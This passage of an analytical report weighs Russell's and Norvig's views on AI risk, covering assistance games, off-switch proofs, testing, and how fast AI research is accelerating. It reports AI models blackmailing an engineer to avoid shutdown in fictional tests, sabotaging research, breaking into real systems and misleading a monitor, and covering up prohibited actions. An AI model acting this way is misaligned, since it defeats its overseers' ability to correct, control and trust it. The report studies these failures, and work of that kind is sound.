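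The machine may also misread the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. Call them A and B. Anyone who wants A must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants B could put it at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 75 percent sure that she wants B. She puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that everyone who wants A would do this, and half of those who want B, so the probability of A becomes

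0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still considers B more likely and completes it. Putting the block on top would only have reinforced its mistake, so she has no move that stops the robot, even though it is trying to help and its arithmetic is correct.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that this strategy is the best possible, and that a computer can find it quickly, in games where every goal has a move that reveals it. In general, assistance games remain too hard to solve exactly. The robot may also read messages into moves that weren't meant to inform it, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it will at least be easier to steer.

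### A person who sees less than the machine

The off-switch result also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Russell and several younger colleagues dropped this assumption eight years later. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with a program that deletes unwanted files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the program was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

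| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the program is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the four combinations yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes leaving the user out of the decision, even though she is perfectly rational and it has the same goals as she does.

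The assistant could fix this by telling her which program it has. She would then agree only when the program matched her system, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. But they also find that giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

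A very capable machine would be in the assistant's position most of the time. It might have read a million documents that bear on a decision, and nobody could pass all of that on to a person in the time available. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will reliably accept shutdown. These include that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. Both assumptions are reasonable for a household robot but poor for a machine that runs a power grid.

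Russell's approach remains viable as a research program despite these objections, but it does not yet guarantee human control. It shows that intelligent machines need not resist being switched off, although his example of the coffee robot suggests they would. It also shifts much of the difficulty from specifying an objective to specifying a good model of people, and his own group has published some of the best evidence of how hard that is.

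### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, nobody knew whether assistance games would work outside tiny examples. Earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals, such as which kind of gemstone a person wanted to collect. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, tried a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft with help from an AI assistant. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

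A standard learning method failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only about 7 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated working out the goal from choosing what to do. Their system, AssistanceZero, predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves, much as a chess program does. Working with a simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

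How the person was simulated mattered a great deal. Models based on near-perfect play predicted real players badly, while models that only imitated real players built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with some planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained them on just 18 recorded games by five people.

Sixteen participants then each built a house four times after a practice round: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation program and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from correction. When it built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

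This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a larger scale, and correction is the behavior Russell most wants to see. But the participants were only correcting the construction of a wall in Minecraft. The assistant had no off switch to protect and nothing to gain by resisting, and the person always had a complete blueprint of what she wanted, which people rarely have outside the game. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a variant in which the assistant earned points only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building. The assistant cooperates because it shares the person's reward, and a small change to that reward could end the cooperation.

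Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask what the user meant, and less reason to flatter, since the judge would not be fooled even if the user was. But the assistant would then be trained to satisfy the judge, which could also be wrong about whether the task was complete.

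### Proof before release

Russell wants companies to prove that a superintelligent machine is safe before they release it. In a January 2026 interview, he admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI. He said it is fairly easy to define for an airplane, which should not touch the ground unless you want it to, but a general AI system has so many uses that nobody could list all the ways it might do harm.

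He therefore proposes starting with a few things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These limits would be useful mainly as a test of whether a company can control its system. If it can't guarantee that the system will stay within a few simple limits, it can hardly guarantee anything more ambitious. A system that respected all of them could still be dangerous in other ways.

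Russell uses the word "proof" for two standards. The off-switch result is a mathematical proof about an idealized robot, so somebody still has to show that a real system matches its assumptions. In the same interview he also asked for a looser standard, a way of making AI safe that convinces the scientific community and that the public broadly accepts. Regulators approve drugs and reactors on roughly this basis. He was also inconsistent about the acceptable risk of extinction. He said it was probably zero, though a month earlier he had testified that humanity would accept about 1 in 100 million per year. No argument about the physical world can show that the risk is zero, so the limit in his testimony is more useful.

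He isn't satisfied with testing because it would take too long to confirm that limit. If a product never fails in n years of use, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per year. To show that a toaster starts a fire less than once in 10,000 years of use, a company needs about 30,000 toaster-years without a fire, which a million toasters provide in 11 days. To show that an AI system causes extinction less than once in 100 million years, a company would need about 300 million years of use without an extinction. Running a million copies would shorten this to 300 years, but only if the copies failed independently, and they would all share the same faults.

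This kind of testing could never meet Russell's limit. A company would need to understand why the system is safe well enough to rule out whole classes of failure in advance. Nobody understands today's models that well, so Russell's demand would mean a long pause.

### The sticker on the toaster

Norvig has more confidence in ordinary engineering. He told Digital Disruption that he wants tools that are useful and "don't make dangerous mistakes", and he thinks the field is on the right track. He puts more weight on validation and testing than on explanations alone. A bank's software might report that it refused a loan because the applicant had too little collateral, which might sound reasonable. To find out whether the software treats people fairly, someone has to run thousands of applications through it and see whether similar people get similar answers.

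The break-ins of 2026 support him on this point. The automated monitor relied on Mythos 5's account of the simulation when it should have checked which computers the model was attacking.

But Norvig doesn't think people can always do without understanding. In the same interview, he described working with a younger colleague on an unfamiliar software package. While Norvig was still reading the manuals, the colleague found two commands that gave the right answer and was ready to move on without knowing how the rest worked. Norvig said that sometimes you get "bitten later" if you don't understand something, and that it is hard to predict when. Developers of large AI models have no manual to read and are mostly in the colleague's position.

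Company policies are the first layer of Norvig's system, and he would add licenses for engineers. He pointed out that anyone can call themselves a software engineer and release a program, whereas people can't just declare themselves civil engineers and build a bridge. He doesn't want to slow the software industry down, so he suggested certifying only people who work on models above a certain level of power.

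Civil engineers can take a licensing exam because people in their field know how much weight a beam will bear. It is less clear what an AI safety exam should cover, since specialists disagree about whether current methods would work on more capable systems. A license could still be useful, because engineers who might lose it for approving an unsafe system would have a reason to refuse. Russell reports that company heads privately wish they could stop. Their engineers may feel the same, and a license would give them a professional duty to cite to their bosses.

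Norvig's last layer is testing by outsiders. He sits on an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, an organization that tests electrical products. He told Digital Disruption that electricity was the last technology "the public thought was going to kill everybody". Underwriters Laboratories then began putting a sticker on appliances to show that they were safe. Consumers trusted the sticker, so manufacturers voluntarily submitted their products for testing. Norvig thinks such nonprofit testers may be more agile than governments.

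The scheme worked without much compulsion because a faulty toaster could electrocute the person who bought it, so buyers had good reason to look for the sticker. With AI, much of the danger falls on other people. A company that buys a cheap, powerful model gets all the savings and bears only a tiny share of any risk to humanity, so it has little reason to pay more for a certified one. Norvig's sticker would probably work well for chatbots that might give their own users bad medical advice. For a risk that everyone shares, somebody would have to make the test compulsory, which would again mean relying on slow governments.

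Unlike a toaster, an AI model may behave differently in a laboratory test than in real use, because it may respond to small differences between the two. Outside testers would therefore need access to a company's internal records and training methods as well as the finished product.

### Learning from accidents

Engineers usually make things safe by studying what goes wrong. When electrical appliances started fires, for example, investigators found the causes, and the next edition of the electrical standards prohibited them. This method works if people survive the accidents, but no one would be left to investigate an extinction.

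Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and companies release 50 generations. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 39 percent. If people can recover from the disaster, they will learn from it and later generations will probably be safer. If it is extinction, they learn nothing from it. Even with a 1 percent risk each time, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 49 generations all go well, so a perfect record would be only weak evidence that the risk is zero.

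In his 2019 article, Russell made a related point against Pinker, who trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with AI. Russell answered that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, and that it had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima. Those accidents also greatly reduced the nuclear industry's growth. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Even someone who cares only about the benefits of AI therefore has reason to prevent accidents rather than wait to learn from them.

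Engineers can use Norvig's method before the worst case happens, though. Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, and the break-ins of 2026 were near misses of a kind. When Anthropic re-created one of them, its newer models did better. Learning from failures in this way is ordinary engineering, and it seems to have done some good. But it depends on small failures resembling large ones. Studying a model that breaks into a company through recklessness may help engineers predict the failures of a more capable model that is equally reckless, but it may help little with one that fails in a way no earlier model could.

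Engineers can also calculate the risk of accidents that have never happened. If a reactor has three safeguards and each fails once in 1,000 emergencies, all three should fail together once in a billion emergencies, provided they fail independently. But if one emergency in 10,000 involves an earthquake that disables all three, they will fail together about once in 10,000 emergencies. AI safeguards are likely to have this problem, since developers often use one language model to monitor another. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation was a second safeguard that failed for the same reason as the first.

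### How far training carries over

Norvig's method needs tests that predict how a model will behave elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem at Anthropic. It started from a known fault in some earlier models, which in fictional tests would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved in one of these ways in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests.

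Training the model on thousands of similar situations in which an assistant resists the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues then tried training instead on conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These worked about as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of other kinds of misbehavior.

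Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. A manufacturer who trains a model to pass a known test may get Norvig's sticker without making the model much safer, and the test then becomes worse at finding faults. Independent testers would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

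Kutasov and colleagues also explain the blackmail differently from Russell. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. If they are right, the model was avoiding shutdown mostly because fictional AIs do. That is easier to fix than a reason to avoid shutdown that follows from almost any goal, though the blackmail could do the same harm in either case.

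Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training on text of this kind can also change the effect of later training. Two models that went through identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Developers can make use of this effect, but an inspector who looked only at the later training would not know that the two models differed.

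These results are encouraging, but they come from a company testing its own methods on its own models, some of them fairly old. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less positive in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and systems and had tried to cover up prohibited actions. Anthropic's regular training already included some of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, so these methods seem to reduce misbehavior without ending it.

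Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read written reasoning will therefore miss more, leaving people with less of the information the machine has, as in the file-deletion example. Lindsey's team is trying to monitor the activity inside the model directly.

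The cover-ups that Lindsey mentions are a problem for both men. Norvig's approach depends on what testers can observe, and a model that hides a forbidden action will look safer than it is. For Russell, they show a limit of the off switch, because the piano's owner can veto the sale only if she hears about it first. A machine in an assistance game would usually have a reason to tell her, since her reaction would show it what she wants. But Garber and colleagues point to earlier research in which even a machine of this kind can gain by tampering with what the person sees.

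### Proofs for real software

Mathematical guarantees of the kind Russell hopes for already exist for some ordinary programs. Engineers state a property exactly, for example that a program never crashes with a memory error, and prove that it holds for every input the program accepts. A separate program can check every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the engineers' reasoning. The work can be extremely slow, as with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify.

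Proofs like this would help Norvig as well as Russell. They can show that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw, which testing cannot do. But each proof guarantees only the specific property it states. A program proven never to crash with a memory error may still do nothing useful, or may consistently cause harm.

To prove that an AI model is safe in the same way, someone would first have to define safe behavior precisely, which brings back Russell's first premise. "Does not harm humanity" has no exact definition of the kind that a memory error has, and a machine-checked proof that a model meets a bad definition would repeat Midas's mistake of asking for the wrong thing. It is also much harder to prove anything about the model itself than about a software library, because the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and few people can interpret.

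The software around the model is a better candidate for proof. Engineers could try to prove that a model has access only to certain computers, that it can't change its own permissions, and that it stops when an authorized person orders it to. This comes close to what Carey asked for in 2017, a small component that people can trust even if everything else is faulty. Such a proof would also have helped with the Claude break-ins, but only if the engineers had accounted for the network connection that somebody left open.

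A proven off switch would weaken Russell's third premise, because it would work even on a machine that had the wrong objective. But someone would still have to know when to use it. Anthropic took months to discover one of the break-ins, and even a perfect switch would have made no difference during that time.

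## When advanced AI arrives and how fast it improves

Russell's fourth premise is that dangerous machines will arrive before anyone has worked out a remedy, such as a perfect off switch, and put it into use. Whether that is true depends on when the machines arrive, how quickly they improve once they are close, and how long the remedy takes.

Russell is more alarmed about AI than Norvig, even though he seems to think advanced AI is further away. Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Russell said in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and in 2026 he still thought AGI needed further breakthroughs.

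### A slow computer that could do anything

Norvig made his argument with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compare language models to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC was huge and slow, but it could carry out instructions in order, repeat them, and choose between them depending on a condition. Given enough time and memory, a machine that can do this can perform any computation, which earlier machines couldn't. Later computers are much faster and more reliable than ENIAC, but no more general.

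Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models took a similar step. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a 1970s program, only dealt with bacterial infections. A language model can discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and follow instructions for tasks its designers never thought of. The models of 2023 also invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. The two men write that fixing every such flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project".

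That remark largely explains how Norvig can think AGI is here and stay calm. Russell fears machines far more capable than people, and Norvig has never claimed that those exist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected even the weaker claim that AGI is here. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared it to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Much of this disagreement is over what "AGI" means, but Norvig's use of the term could mislead people. Saying that AGI arrived years ago and nothing terrible happened makes its arrival sound harmless, and someone who uses "AGI" in the stronger sense could wrongly take that as evidence that the machines they have in mind are safe.

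The 2023 essay also fits awkwardly with Norvig's habit of calling AI a tool. He and Agüera y Arcas describe a system that could research a market, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and adjust its advertising. They write that such an AI "no longer seems much like a screwdriver". They thought models that could reliably run the whole operation were probably imminent.

Norvig may once have expected AGI to take much longer. Someone who spoke to him briefly at a 2012 conference later recalled online that Norvig thought AGI was probably a few centuries away and that good outcomes from it could be hard to get. This is weak evidence, because the commenter wasn't sure of the memory and Norvig may have been using "AGI" for something much more capable than the systems he called AGI in 2023. The recollection is at least believable, since Norvig told Digital Disruption that the progress of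 recent years was "certainly unanticipated by me". If it is right, he went from thinking AGI was centuries away to thinking it had arrived in the space of eleven years, and he seems to have grown no more alarmed.

### Russell's missing breakthroughs

Russell has usually avoided giving dates. In *Human Compatible* he recalls telling a meeting in Davos in 2015 that superhuman AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Newspapers reported this as a much more urgent warning than he had intended. In 2016 he answered "more than 25 years" in a survey that offered only a few choices.

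Russell likes to explain his caution with a story from nuclear physics, which he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe tell in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that something is far off, but it is only one case, and Minsky's summer of computer vision is an example of the opposite mistake. Together they suggest wide uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, more than an early date.

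Russell has fairly consistently thought that larger language models won't be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 he told *New Scientist* that the benefits of conventional scaling (training bigger models on more data) had plateaued about a year earlier. In January 2026 he still assumed that AGI needed breakthroughs that hadn't happened yet, and his gut feeling was that they had a 25 percent chance of arriving before the investment bubble bursts.

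Progress didn't plateau, however. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what models can do. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speedup began in April 2024, about when Russell thought scaling had run out. Epoch AI links it to models that reason at length before answering and to more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

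Both findings can be true, because the gains needn't have come from size. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he wrote in December that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Russell therefore seems to have been right that size alone would not be enough. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers found other ways to improve the models, and did so faster than before.

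### Twenty-five years away

In 2016, Russell and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued publicly about whether a distant danger is a reason to stay calm. Etzioni had surveyed fellow experts on when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent of those who replied chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

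Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* was Etzioni's main target, had asked highly cited AI researchers about one, and more than half saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell was one of the people who had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni, who counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would imply that nobody should worry about climate change.

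In a short, friendly reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and left the remaining differences to be resolved over time.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. Whether a distant danger justifies waiting depends on how long the remedy takes and how sure one is of the date. If superintelligence were certain to be more than 25 years away and a remedy took 10, people could safely do nothing for 15 years. But suppose it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years, so that the average wait is still 25 years. Then the chance that it arrives before a 10-year remedy is ready is:

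- 20 percent if work starts today
- 40 percent if work starts in 10 years
- 70 percent if work starts in 25 years

The best argument for waiting is that early researchers may solve the wrong problem because they don't know what the machines will look like. Something like this happened to Russell. His 2016 work on the off switch was about a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences, but the machines that arrived were language models whose goals nobody can read. The earlier work wasn't wasted, but much of it has yet to be applied to the systems that companies build.

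### Norvig's case against a hard takeoff

When advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will improve are separate questions. Norvig's calm about extinction risk has more to do with how fast he expects AI to improve than with when he expects it to arrive. He told Digital Disruption that he doesn't believe in a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very fast, and gave several reasons.

He thinks people get used to gradual change. People once had to drive to a library to look something up, and now they carry most of the world's information in a pocket. If that had happened in a day, he said, everyone would have called it a singularity. Someone in 1990 who suddenly got a chatbot from 2025 would have said AGI had arrived.

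He also expects the leading companies to stay roughly level. He rejects the scenario in which one team finds a trick that doubles its model's ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaves the rest of the world behind. So far the top groups have kept pace with each other. He expects a few of them to take most of the market, but small models have also become capable, and many customers want to run AI on their own premises.

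His last reason comes from economics. On a chart of American economic output over the past hundred years, he sees a fairly steady line in which only the Great Depression and the Second World War stand out. The personal computer doesn't show up. China grew by about 10 percent a year when it adopted several decades of technology at once, and Norvig thinks one could argue that AI will do something similar. He recalled a meeting where economists and AI researchers predicted growth some 20 years ahead. Their answers ranged from 1,000 percent to "the complete destruction of civilization", with a median of about 10 percent.

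These are good reasons to doubt that one company will suddenly rule the world, but they are less relevant to Russell's worry. People can get used to a technology without making it safe, and may ignore warnings more easily once it seems ordinary. Norvig himself fears that job losses may come too fast for people to adapt. Companies can all be reckless even if none pulls ahead, and a close race gives each of them more reason to hurry. A technology's effect on economic growth is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do, since nobody could tell from a chart of American output that nuclear weapons exist.

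Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also base an argument for gradual change on how researchers measure ability. Small models fail nearly every problem in five-digit arithmetic, while models above a certain size solve most of them, which looks like a sudden leap. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed that the leap comes partly from how answers are scored. If models get credit for each correct digit, scores rise smoothly as models get larger. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take this as a reason to doubt that superintelligent abilities could emerge suddenly.

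But the world often marks like the stricter examiner. A plan with 20 steps may fail if any one of them goes wrong. If each step succeeds or fails independently, a steady rise in accuracy has these results:

| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the last two rows, a model's accuracy at each step rises by only nine percentage points, but the model goes from usually failing at a long plan to usually succeeding. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice some mistakes and try again. Still, AI's ability can grow gradually while the number of things it can do, including dangerous ones, increases rather abruptly.

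### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The scenario that Norvig rejects has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a time T, and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The total time is

T + rT + r²T + r³T + … = T / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

All the doublings, however many there are, then finish within a fixed time. If the first takes a week and r is 1/7, as in Norvig's first two steps, they finish within about 8.2 days. If r is 1, every doubling takes as long as the first and the total time has no limit. If r is above 1, progress keeps slowing.

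Values of r that look similar can lead to very different futures. Here the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times the ability) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 15.9 years | Never |

No physical machine can double its ability forever, so r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, must eventually rise to 1 or above. The important question is how far AI gets before then. If the first doubling takes a year and r stays at 0.5, doublings take less than a week after only six doublings. If r stays at 0.9, reaching that speed takes 38 doublings, and ability would have grown about 275 billion times. Progress would probably hit some limit long before that. A hard takeoff therefore needs an r well below 1, or a first doubling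 that is already very short.

Two things largely determine r when AI helps to improve AI. Each doubling makes research faster, because better AI does more of the work, but it may also make the next doubling harder, because researchers have already used the easy ideas:

r = (how many times more work the next doubling needs) / (how many times faster the research goes)

If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work and research goes 1.2 times as fast, r is 1.25 and progress slows. If research goes twice as fast, r is 0.75 and progress accelerates. Computer chips are a useful precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, so r stayed close to 1. Better tools and many more engineers were only just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

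The speed of research also depends on the work AI can't do. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. The rest might include waiting for experiments to finish, building data centers, or getting a person to decide what to try next. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have improved recent models more.

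The technology writer Ramez Naam does not expect an intelligence explosion, because he doubts that AI's help with research is strong enough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In this report's terms, he thinks r would be above 1 if AI's own help were the only thing speeding up research. He still expects very rapid progress because companies keep adding people and computers.

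Even T is hard to measure. One way is to estimate how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the older estimate, from data up to 2023, at about a factor of 3 per year (a doubling every 7.6 months), and a newer one at 16 to 60 (a doubling every two to three months). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale, gives about 6 (a doubling every 4.6 months). The highest estimate is for matching an ability that another model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. Because the methods differ, the newer numbers can't show that doubling times are getting shorter.

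### AI research at twice the speed

Some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research finally came in the fall of 2026, when a team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

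The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 with models from all developers included. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the conclusion follows.

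The result still counts against Naam, who had written in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. But it doesn't refute his main argument, because two periods are too few to show whether the pace doubled once or will keep doubling, as it would in a takeoff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the result far more pessimistically. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that AI might do nearly all of its research by the end of 2027. Both are extending a short trend, which could speed up or slow down.

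OpenAI published its own figures on November 18, in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to its research.

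A success rate that doubles in seven months is impressive, but it can't keep doubling for long because it can't exceed 100 percent. It also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rate understates progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and it overstates the agents' ability if researchers mostly assign tasks they expect the agents to complete.

None of this is a hard takeoff, which would take days or weeks, so Norvig's prediction has held up on that narrow point. But he also expected steady improvement that people would get used to, which fits less well with a company whose progress may have doubled in speed within a year. AI could also improve much more slowly than in a hard takeoff and still much faster than past technologies did. A rise to superintelligence over two years would be gradual compared with Norvig's week, day and hour, but most governments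 take longer than that to pass a major law.

Past forecasts are another reason not to rely on slow progress. In October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters may now overcorrect, though, and most of these predictions were about AI's capabilities or revenue, which are easier to predict than its effects on society.

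### From the laboratory to the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects on society will take decades, even if AI itself improves quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a fuller case for gradual change than Norvig has. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

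Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that most predictions treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and eventually industries reorganize around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital can't adopt a new system as fast as a laboratory can train one, because the hospital has to test the system, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in a world with advanced AI, more and more of people's work will consist of controlling it.

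In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to AI that improves itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. For example, even a brilliant program needs someone's permission to run a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the technical and social parts of a 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the much more alarming scenario *AI 2027*. They found him eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society.

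This is the best reason to think fast progress in the laboratory need not mean fast change elsewhere. Slower change would also give people many chances to notice and correct mistakes, which would weaken Russell's third premise as well as his fourth. But the argument assumes that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-ins of 2026 are a counterexample, because Claude damaged real organizations during its developer's own security tests, without any hospital, bank or government having to adopt AI first.

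AI companies also have the least reason of any customer to wait before using a new model, because they can use it in their own research the day they finish it, without having to sell it or get a regulator's approval. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would therefore do little to delay the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. It would limit what the resulting AI could do, unless that AI could break into computer systems.

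Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to predict what happens after the period they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Russell worries mostly about what happens after that period. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody can prepare for it yet, and that drastic measures taken now could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

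### Norvig's unwritten exceptions

Norvig himself predicted slow progress in November 2025, when he said that agents able to discover an airline's unwritten rules were "still a generation away". He could have meant a generation of people or of AI models, but he added that knowledgeable staff would stay valuable "for the next number of years", so he probably expected such agents to take years to arrive.

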